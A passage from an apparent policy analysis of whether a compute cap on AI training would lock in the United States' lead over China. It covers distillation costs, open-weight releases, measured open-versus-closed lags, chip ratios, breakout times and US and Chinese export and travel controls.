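which is about a three-hundredth of what it took to pretrain the same model on 10 trillion tokens. It is also well below the 10²³ FLOP of further training that MIRI's draft treaty would allow on an existing model. Using all 151 million of Alibaba's alleged exchanges would take about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the draft allows for an existing model. Reinforcement learning with the teacher as a grader would need more compute still, because the student has to attempt each task many times.

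Much of the computation runs on the leader's chips. If the teacher had a trillion weights, processing those 32 billion tokens would take about 6.4 × 10²² FLOP, over three times as much as training the student on them. A trailing power that is short of chips therefore rents some of the leader's chips when it distils, though it still needs its own to train and run the student.

A low cap would limit the student model more than the distillation itself. Any newly pretrained student would have to stay under the cap, and the Berkeley experiment suggests that a weak student learns little from a strong teacher beyond its style. China already has large models that a treaty like MIRI's would let it keep, so distillation would help China more than it would help a country that had to start with a small model.

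The leader can also make distillation much harder by closing accounts, verifying customers and hiding the model's reasoning. These measures don't work against a thief who already has the weights. The agencies' September advisory also recommends secretly giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers, so that they might unknowingly train on poor data. This could also harm innocent customers. Anthropic's safeguards seem less harmful to them, since the company reported that they could block fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests. If all this failed, the leader could sell only a weaker model and keep its best one for internal use, where distillers could not query it.

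The leading companies are less likely to cut off access completely while they make their money by selling answers to millions of strangers. Restrictions also can't take back answers that distillers have already saved. Like a stolen model, an archive of answers would stay useful much longer under a cap at the leader's level than in an open race. A trailing power that expected a cap would therefore have good reason to collect as many answers as it could before signing, as France and China hurried through their last nuclear tests in 1995 and 1996.

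## Open-weight releases and how far they trail closed models

A state can copy a model without spies or disguised accounts if the developer has published the weights. The leading American companies keep their best models closed. If they published them, China would catch up on the day of each release. In 2026 most of the strong open-weight models came from Chinese companies, and the best American ones came from Meta and Amazon, which trail OpenAI and Anthropic.

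### From Llama to Ergo

After the first LLaMA leaked, Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Llama 2's largest version was the first open model to come near the frontier. Chinese companies badly needed such a model because the United States had cut them off from the most powerful AI chips in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many of these companies built their first language models on Llama or its architecture, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025).

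DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 under a licence that let anyone use, change and redistribute it. Nvidia then had the largest one-day loss of market value in American stock market history. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody did economically valuable work with R1. That looks exaggerated, since at least 72 Chinese local government agencies had reportedly installed DeepSeek models by March 2025.

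In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen models overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. In April 2026, Alibaba released its third closed model. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist writing in the Taipei Times, called this a break with the open approach, but she expected Chinese companies to mix open and closed releases rather than stop publishing models.

Two other Chinese developers soon produced stronger open models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 by August. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, in mid-July. Cloutier and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 and K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich. Moonshot then trained K3 further, with much more reinforcement learning, to make K3.1 Pro. It began selling access on 23 October and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release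 the weights by 4 November. It met that deadline, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a service, but announced in August that it would publish weights again, and released Muse Spark Open on 15 October. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Earlier that week Meta had unveiled a stronger model, Muse Wonder. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta plans to keep Muse Wonder closed.

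Amazon published its first open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. It has 1.1 trillion weights, and Amazon designed it for software engineering and other long tasks.

### Why the followers publish

A company that gives away its model has to earn money some other way. Alibaba, China's largest cloud provider, hopes that people who adopt its Qwen models will run them on its computers. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as the base for its main language model, which could bring Alibaba customers across Southeast Asia. Meinhardt and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business, so they work with other providers and install models on clients' own machines.

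Moonshot sells access to its models itself. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company charges half as much for K3.1 Pro as Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot also held back the weights for twelve days, so it was the only seller during that time. Its licence for an earlier model, Kimi K2, required large commercial users to credit Moonshot.

Amazon said customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American company, according to Mzekandaba's *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (2026). Ergo also helps Amazon advertise its chips. Millward's *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (2026) reports that Ergo writes more than 400 tokens a second on the standard version of Amazon's cloud service and 2,200 on a new Amazon chip. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that Meta could afford to publish Llama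 because selling access to models was not its business.

Chinese developers also publish weights because doing so wins smaller companies attention abroad and credibility among researchers, and weakens the position of American companies that charge high prices. Competition pushes reluctant companies to follow. The chief executive of the search company Baidu had been among China's strongest advocates of closed models, but Baidu published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

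The Chinese government has promoted open-source technology since at least 2017, and in diplomacy it contrasts Chinese openness with American export controls. But Meinhardt and colleagues found that the government mostly created good conditions for publishing and seldom paid developers directly. DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support. The government could also withdraw its support for openness, for example after a serious accident or a threat to national security.

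These reasons all weigh more for a company that is behind. Few customers will pay a high price for the second-best model, so its owner loses little by giving it away and gains users. The owner of the best model would lose its main source of income. Meta's decision to publish Muse Spark Open and keep Muse Wonder closed fits this pattern. OpenAI's releases in August 2025 fit it too, since the company published gpt-oss-120b on the 5th and released GPT-5 as a closed model on the 7th. Epoch AI scores the open model at 140.8 on its capability index and GPT-5 at 150.0. Even o3, which OpenAI had been selling since April, scores 147.3.

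If this explanation is right, a compute cap at or below the leader's level would make the leaders even less willing to publish weights, because their best models would keep their commercial value for years.

### How researchers measure the lag

Suppose that the best open-weight model on day t has a score s on some test, and that T(s) is the first day on which a closed model reached that score. The lag is then

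L = t − T(s)

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale from year to year. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
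| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. By 3 December its lag had grown from 64 days to 93, because nobody had released a better open-weight model. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

A model's lag is therefore shortest on the day it is released. If a company published a new model every 100 days, and each was 64 days behind on release, the average lag over time would be 64 + 50 = 114 days, or nearly four months.

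Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed model by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last day on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. Because index scores are estimates, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When it required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months for the period since January 2023.

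In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the company behind the Firefox browser reached a similar answer from METR's measurements of task length. METR estimates how long a task takes a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. By Mozilla's calculation, the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and the length that closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months. The lag follows from those two numbers:

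5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla also found that the task length for open models doubled faster than for closed models, every 3.9 months. At those rates, open models would catch up in under a year, but Mozilla calls its calculation simplified, and small changes in either rate would shift that date a lot.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British institute AISI in July 2026, put the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In AISI's own tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on 70 short tasks that each tested a particular skill. It did worse on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months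 older. AISI trusts the second result less because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

All the closed models that AISI matched with open ones came out before Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI puts that model about seven months ahead of the trend on an index of hacking tests, and AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open models will make a similar jump. Some developers may decide not to try, so a published model can lack abilities that its developer could have given it. Moonshot, for example, removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data before it published the weights, as Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

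The choice of index explains much of the remaining disagreement. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that when K3 appeared, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China's lag had shrunk from six to eight months to "a matter of weeks". On Artificial Analysis's main index, K3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Raschka's figures imply that Fable 5 came out around 9 June, which puts K3 about five weeks behind on that index. Raschka's 95-day lag comes from a different Artificial Analysis index and includes the roughly two-week wait for the weights.

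These figures measure the lag between open and closed models, but a treaty negotiator needs the lag between China and the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open or closed, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That is longer than the three months it found for open models over roughly the same period, probably because Meta's Llama was the leading open-weight model for part of it. By December 2026 China had taken the open-weight lead, and Raschka put its best open model about three months ahead of the best American one.

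### Why the true lag is probably longer

Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, and followers seem to do this more than leaders. Epoch AI reports evidence that open models do worse than closed ones on private tests, and names such training as a plausible cause. The scores Amazon (2026) published when it released Ergo show how large the effect could be. They cover DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, and a private test of tasks from Amazon's own businesses that it kept out of training.

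| Model | Weights | DeepSWE (public) | Amazon's private test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | open | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 71.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 71.2 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 69.2 | 55.3 |

K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 by almost 7 points on the public test but lost to it by almost 27 on the private one. The closed model with the nearest score on the private test was GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released 195 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. That is three times the lag Raschka measured, although Amazon did not test every closed model released in between.

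Amazon competes with Moonshot and chose the tasks, so it had a motive to make K3.1 Pro look weak. But Amazon's own model shows the same pattern against Opus 5.5, and Amazon had no reason to invent that. The private tasks may also demand different skills. The gap was even wider on Amazon's longest tasks, where K3.1 Pro scored 13.1 and Ergo 20.5, compared with 72.6 for Claude Fable 5.2.

Cloutier and colleagues object to measuring the lag with any single set of tests over many years. People design a test to distinguish between the models of their time. Developers then raise their models' scores until nearly all good models are close to the maximum, and the gap on the test disappears even if the real gap remains. This has probably happened with FrontierSWE, a test of fixing software faults. In Mozilla's September figures, K3 scored 81.2 on it and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.6. On a second version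 of the test, Amazon lists K3.1 Pro at 29.3 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 69.9.

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, in which developers first made models larger, then taught them to reason, and then trained them to act as agents. At the start of each era, one leading company jumps ahead, and the others work out what it did and catch up. Using tests suited to each era, they found that open models took half as long as in the previous era to match the first closed model. This is the best reason to expect short lags in future, but it rests on only two comparisons between eras. The method also measures how long followers take to match the model that opened an era, and by then the leader has usually released better ones.

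All the measurements leave out unreleased models, such as the three on Anthropic's published charts. Chinese companies may also hold some models back, but they have less reason to, since they are trying to win customers from the leaders. A cap that exempted existing models would also exempt the unreleased ones.

Four months is therefore better treated as a minimum, and six or seven seems more realistic for long and unfamiliar tasks. Even a correct figure in months would be of limited use once a treaty froze the frontier, because the lag would grow by a day every day even though the leader was no longer improving. The difference in ability on the day the treaty took effect would matter more. In early 2026, Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

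### Whose release closes the gap

An open-weight release can keep a compute cap from freezing the leader's advantage only if the leader's own laboratories publish a model better than those the trailing power already has. Meta came close to doing this in 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, which Chinese companies could download and which was only 71 days behind the best closed model at its release.

American releases in 2026 gave China much less. Muse Spark Open scored 28.1 on Amazon's private test, well below K3.1 Pro and below GLM-5.3, which scored 44.3. Ergo beat both Chinese models, so Chinese engineers might learn something from it, but it was about 20 points behind Opus 5.5. A release would give China the American lead only if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google published the models that earn their revenue.

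When Moonshot publishes a model's weights, China gains no capability from the United States, because a Chinese company already had them. Americans may gain more than China does, as Cursor did when it built its coding model on Kimi K2.5. Some of Kimi K3's ability may have come from Claude through distillation, but Moonshot would have had that ability whether or not it published the weights.

Outsiders can test the weights from such a release and see that China is months behind, not years. This evidence makes a high cap look harmless to China, since its companies would probably reach the ceiling soon after the Americans. It is much less useful for judging a low cap, because Chinese companies kept the lag short by training ever larger models, which a low cap would forbid.

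Chinese open-weight releases give countries without leading developers models that are less capable than the leader's but that they still could not have trained themselves. According to Mozilla, seven of the ten most-used models on the routing service OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese models with open weights. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, nearly ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. A government that saved a copy before such a treaty took effect would have a model that nobody could lawfully train again.

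It would also hold that model without anyone's permission. But many countries will not run the weights on their own machines. The Chinese company Huawei, for example, has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa. A customer who relies on that service can lose access, even though the weights are free.

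## What a copied model does not bring with it

A government that downloads a free model and runs it on Huawei's cloud has the weights but not the chips. A spy agency that stole the best American model might not be much better off. Premise 3 of the argument for a frozen lead says the trailing power cannot get the capability another way. The theft would undermine that premise, but only for that one model. Premise 4 says what the leader keeps stays valuable, and after a theft the leader would still have the data, methods and staff that produced the model, and far more chips to run it on.

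### What the file leaves out

Model weights do not record which data the developer trained on, or in what proportions. American developers add private material such as search results and social media feeds to public web pages, and even turn old microfilm into training text, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. These developers guard the mixture as a trade secret. Open-weight releases can leave out the same information (Krywko, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, 2026).

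To train a successor, a thief would need its own data and methods. A large training run uses thousands of chips for long periods, and some always fail, so engineers have to keep one failure from ruining a run that costs millions of dollars. As in weapon design, people learn part of this only by doing it. Chinese developers have done it many times, but a smaller country with a stolen model might have nobody with that experience.

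The thief would also need software that spreads the model over many chips, gives it tools and stores its notes during long tasks. Much of this software is freely available, but most of it was written for Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI considers the software for Huawei's chips far less mature, so those chips probably achieve less of their rated performance.

Skilled people are probably what China lacks least among the things a copied model does not include. The writer Dan Wang observes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that higher pay and better access to compute draw many Chinese researchers to American companies. But others go home or never leave. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, turned down a job at Apple and returned to Beijing, while DeepSeek reportedly made a point of hiring researchers trained in China, according to CEPA.

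In an open race, the most serious gap left by copying a model is that the trailing power still lacks the leader's next one. Capping training at the leader's level makes this gap matter less, but it does not give the trailing power more chips.

### Identical weights, unequal chips

Suppose that two states hold the same model. State A has a million H100s and State B has 100,000. The model has 100 billion weights, so it needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but assume that it manages only a fifth of that, because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. On average, each chip then produces

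(0.2 × 10¹⁵) / (2 × 10¹¹) = 1,000 tokens a second

If an AI agent works at 50 tokens a second, each chip supports 20 agents. State A can run 20 million agents at once and State B can run 2 million.

State A could instead run only as many agents as State B and let each one work ten times as long on its task, or make ten attempts and keep the best. Suppose that one attempt at a hard problem succeeds 10 per cent of the time and that a computer can check the answer. Ten independent attempts then succeed at least once with a probability of

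1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

With identical weights, State A would solve about two-thirds of such problems and State B a tenth.

The tenfold difference matters much less for tasks that need little computing. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest test network at a median cost of $168, so a state with 100,000 chips could run many such attacks. It would run short of chips if it tried to search all its own software for flaws or supply agents to a whole economy. A nuclear power can deter an attack with fewer warheads than its rival has, and a state with a stolen model may likewise need only enough chips for its most important purposes.

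### How many more chips the United States has

The example's ratio of ten to one is close to the real one. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Wang gives a ratio of roughly seven to one. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, puts the ratio at about nine to one.

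| Comparison | Source | United States to China |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | Epoch AI | 7 to 1 |
| Total compute capacity | Freedom Frequency | 7 to 1 |
| Total AI compute | Parrack | 9 to 1 |
| One leading developer in each country | Parrack | 3.5 to 1 |
| Output of Nvidia and Huawei in 2026 | Epoch AI | about 25 to 1 |

If State A still has a million chips, a ratio of seven to nine would let State B run between 2.2 and 2.9 million agents. The gap also seems to be growing. The American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average.

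Smuggling makes China's total compute hard to estimate. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's compute. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the high end, China would have nearly 50% more compute than the median implies.

The much lower ratio between individual developers is probably the better guide to normal competition, because Epoch AI found that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories. National totals would matter more if governments took control of the chips in an emergency.

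Comparing chips by arithmetic speed alone also exaggerates the American advantage in running models. A chip has to read the weights from memory again for each token it writes, so memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic speed does. Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs less than a sixth as many low-precision operations a second as Nvidia's B300, but it reads memory half as fast and may cost half as much. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips of three types in 2026. If all of Nvidia's 5.9 million chips were B300s, Huawei's chips would have roughly 8 per cent of their combined memory speed. Measured by arithmetic, Huawei's share is under 4 per cent. By either measure, the United States gains far more capacity each year than China does.

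### Moonshot runs short

In July 2026 Moonshot had one of the world's best models but could not serve everyone who wanted it. It stopped taking new subscriptions on 19 July, days after unveiling Kimi K3, according to Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026). TechNode (2026) reported that requests in the first 48 hours had brought the company's computers close to their limit, and that it was keeping all available capacity for existing subscribers. PYMNTS's *Moonshot Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions as Demand Overwhelms Compute* quotes a post in which Moonshot said its AI chips were under strain.

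The pause showed that a company can train an excellent model and still be unable to run it for everyone who will pay. Investors had drawn the opposite lesson from K3 two days earlier, and they had a point about training. Fortune (2026) reported that chip shares fell because the model seemed to show that American companies could not keep a long lead just by outspending Chinese ones on compute.

Moonshot is a start-up, so its shortage of chips is only indirect evidence about China. The shortage is partly due to a lack of money. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. In an emergency, the Chinese government might reassign chips from a much larger company, such as Alibaba, to Moonshot's model.

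Moonshot had promised to publish K3's weights by 27 July, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that this would "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others had built. A government using a stolen model in secret could hardly ask foreign cloud companies to run it, so it would have to rely on its own chips.

### When models do the research

A developer with more chips has always been able to run more experiments, but its staff had to think of them and write the code. When a model can do that work, the developer can use extra chips to run more copies of the model as well as more experiments. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is open to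 some doubt, but even half that share would be a large change in six months.

Ten times as many AI researchers make discoveries less than ten times as fast, because many repeat each other's work or wait for results. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese rival might do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. That speedup is roughly the square root of the compute ratio. If the same relationship held between the two countries, nine times the chips would mean research about three times as fast.

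Even a modest difference in research speed produces a growing lead. Suppose that the trailing power's methods become twice as efficient each year and that the leader does research 1.9 times as fast. The leader's methods then improve by a factor of 2¹·⁹, or about 3.7, each year. If both start with equally efficient methods and neither learns from the other, the leader's methods are 1.9 times as efficient as its rival's after one year and 6.5 times after three, on top of its advantage in chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, similarly argues that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage".

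Stealing the weights would still help the trailing power a good deal, because its AI researchers would then be as capable as the leader's, though there would be fewer of them. If it also stole the leader's methods every year, it would lose little by doing research more slowly, but the thefts would have to keep succeeding.

A cap on training compute would leave most of the leader's advantage in computing power intact. It would not apply to running a finished model, and most experiments are far smaller than any proposed ceiling. The leader could also train several models at the ceiling in the time the trailing power needed to train one. However, the cap would stop the leader from testing its discoveries in training runs above the ceiling, which matters because many past improvements helped large runs most.

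MIRI's draft treaty would also prohibit much of the research itself, but inspectors would struggle to tell whether millions of agents in a data centre were improving training methods or doing accounting. Even if they could tell, the leader would still have more agents for its economy and armed forces.

Parrack discusses a different limit, which caps the compute that laboratories use for research and development but not the compute they use to run finished models. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China uses half a unit for research and the United States matches it, the United States has 8.5 units left for running models and China has 0.5, which would give the United States a 17 to 1 advantage in AI workers. Parrack presents this as a reason the United States could accept a slowdown, but it gives China an equally good reason to complain that such a limit preserves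 an American lead.

### Is compute a lasting advantage?

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that the United States would keep its advantage in total compute. After K3 appeared, CEPA similarly called compute "the deciding factor" now that the models were so close.

Anthropic argues at greatest length that Chinese companies have enough talent, energy and data but too few chips, and have stayed close only by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. Anthropic thinks the United States might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped all three. This is the outcome Chinese diplomats fear, although Anthropic wants to achieve it through export controls, not a compute cap.

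Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since it competes with the Chinese companies whose access to chips it wants the government to restrict. Its figures on the compute gap are nonetheless close to Epoch AI's. The forecast of a lasting lead is harder to check. CEPA agrees that compute is important but expects export controls to gain only "a handful of years".

A rough calculation also suggests years and not decades. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If China's capacity grew at that rate, it would reach ten times its present size in

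ln(10) / ln(3.3) ≈ 1.9 years

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from late 2025, also equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. But American compute would grow too, so China would catch up only if its compute grew faster.

Chinese developers hope to need fewer chips. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said that a lack of compute had "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency", Fortune reported. The results are impressive, but American companies can copy any method that a Chinese company publishes and use it on more chips. Efficiency therefore does little to change the ratio between what the two countries can do with their chips, but it does help China reach any fixed goal, such as running enough agents to protect its power grid.

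Chinese chips are improving as well. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, partly because official Nvidia exports had paused. Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. But Huawei depends on scarce high-speed memory. If it can use only Chinese-made memory, Epoch AI expects its output to stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028, and does not expect Huawei to catch up by 2030.

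American policy could change the ratio faster than Huawei can. In January 2026 the United States began considering licences to sell Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, to China. The Institute for Progress (IFP 2026), a Washington think tank, calculated that the rule could permit sales of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of all the chips China could manufacture that year. IFP also found the H200 nearly as good as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for many kinds of inference. The advantage in chips therefore depends heavily on US policy, and a compute cap neither creates nor removes it.

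### China's industrial data

Luong argues that Americans may be focusing on the wrong competition. Many useful industrial models are small, and China has more factories to use them in. A Chinese manufacturer can take a free model, train it further on pictures from its own production line and run it on cheap hardware in the factory. Using the model then produces more data for improving it. In one Guangdong factory, AI inspection using high-definition cameras cut equipment repairs by 20 per cent and saved more than a million renminbi ($140,000) a year.

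Export controls on the most advanced chips hardly affect this cycle, and a compute cap wouldn't affect it much either. Training a model with 7 billion weights on a billion tokens of factory data takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which even MIRI's draft treaty would allow without permission. Copying the finished model would not give an American rival the factory or its future data. A cap would therefore leave China with an advantage of its own.

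So far China's advantage looks smaller than the American one. A saving of $140,000 matters to a factory but is too small to affect the balance of power, and Luong also reports serious obstacles. Chinese law restricts the sharing of personal data, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has described the country's good data as "fragmented and scattered". Industrial data would help China most in robotics and manufacturing, and much less in hacking or research into better AI, where the number of agents matters more. If robots become as important as China's planners expect, the balance of power could change considerably.

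### If the agreement collapses

In arms control, breakout means leaving an agreement, openly or in secret, and quickly building what it prohibited. Under a compute cap, the time a state needs to break out is

t = C / (n × r)

where C is the training compute of the forbidden model, n is the number of chips working on it and r is the number of operations each chip performs per second.

Suppose both powers hold the same model under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, and each tries to train a new one with 10²⁷ FLOP after the agreement collapses. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leader would need about 73 days with 160,000 H100s. If the trailing power had a seventh to a ninth as many chips, it would need 1.4 to 1.8 years. Having copied the old model would not shorten that run, although the trailing power might copy the new model when the leader finished it.

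Secret preparation could offset a shortage of chips. The Soviet Union ended the nuclear test moratorium in September 1961 with a large series of explosions that it had prepared while the moratorium still held. In the example, the trailing power would need a secret head start of 1.2 to 1.6 years to finish the forbidden model first, which would give inspectors a long time to notice tens of thousands of chips in use. A government that gathered its chips for a single run while its rival's were divided among competing companies would need a shorter head start. Parrack treats this as one of the main objections to relying on the American advantage.

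Having more chips than China makes it safer for the United States to accept a cap, because it could quickly regain its lead if China cheated. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* still requires reciprocal restraint from China. The US chip advantage makes a cap less attractive to China, which would probably lose any race that followed the cap's collapse. But China would have that disadvantage without a cap too. Signing would worsen its position only if the agreement also slowed its chip industry, as MIRI's proposed ban on research into better chips would.

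## Laws and treaty clauses that stop weights from spreading

Governments partly decide how fast copying erodes a lead. They can forbid companies to send weights abroad, publish them or sell access to them, and can keep the people who know the methods in the country. The United States and China each tried some of these measures in 2025 and 2026, but neither blocked the main routes of copying for long. A compute cap would give both countries a stronger reason to block them.

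### American controls on weights and access

The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 contained the first American export control on model weights. President Joe Biden's administration issued the rule a week before leaving office, mainly to limit where advanced chips could go. Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025) reports that it also barred developers from sending the weights of the most advanced closed models to "non-trusted actors". The control on weights applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Caixin Global's *Detailed explanation of new US export controls on AI chips* (2025), it covered weights that any developer in the world had produced with American chips. A Japanese company that trained such a model on Nvidia chips might have needed the US government's permission to send the weights to a third country.

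Open-weight models were exempt because officials thought their economic and social benefits outweighed the threat. Closed models weaker than the best open one were also exempt, so the control would have loosened automatically as open models improved. Axios reported that one official put the American lead over China at 6 to 18 months and said that "every minute counts".

*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) had described the reasoning behind such a rule a month earlier. Supporters wanted to keep advanced chips and weights within a small group of American allies that would include Britain and probably Japan and South Korea, but not India, Saudi Arabia or Turkey. Many thought a longer lead over China was reason enough, and some also argued that having fewer competitors would leave more room for safety. Opponents expected American companies to lose foreign customers to Chinese suppliers,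 and wanted American models to spread as widely as possible.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. More than a year later, the Commerce Department had neither issued the promised replacement nor strictly enforced the old rule, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade bulletin from the city of Shenzhen.

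In a much harsher step, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 12 June 2026, placing the company's best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export control at once. Anthropic would need a separate licence for each transaction that provided them to anyone outside the United States or to any foreigner inside it. To be sure of complying, it cut off every customer within hours, including the American ones. The Shenzhen bulletin suggests that the order used the legal category for model weights created by the Diffusion rule. If so, the rule still gave the government the power to shut down models, even though the government had promised to withdraw it.

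The department withdrew the order on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks in advance, report malicious activity, and work with the government on how it releases future models. A later issue of 深圳市商务发展促进中心's bulletin reports that officials had feared military users in countries such as China and Russia. OpenAI, under similar pressure, had limited its new GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he supported thorough safety tests but strongly disliked the government choosing a company's customers.

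The order showed that a government can cut off foreign access to a leading model almost immediately. While it lasted, hardly anyone could distil either model through Anthropic's service. But Anthropic also lost nearly all the customers for its best products, which may be why the order lasted only 18 days. A narrower order would require Anthropic to know every user's nationality, and the Chinese companies accused of distilling Claude had already used resellers to hide where they were from.

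Washington has been more cautious about open weights. Winter-Levy mentions that influential Republicans had helped lead bipartisan bills to stop American companies from releasing open-weight models. The idea of a ban returned in the summer of 2026 and drew the joint letter of protest from Nvidia, Meta and other technology companies. No ban followed, and Meta and Amazon published new weights that autumn and winter. A ban on American releases would have deprived China of little, because the leading American companies already kept their best models closed. A ban on using Chinese models would have hurt American companies that build on them, such as Cursor, while China would still have had the weights.

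### Announcement No. 48

China began by restricting people's travel. In May 2026, leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Such a rule protects knowledge that the weights do not contain. It probably also slows what Chinese researchers learn from colleagues abroad, which is a disadvantage for a country that is behind.

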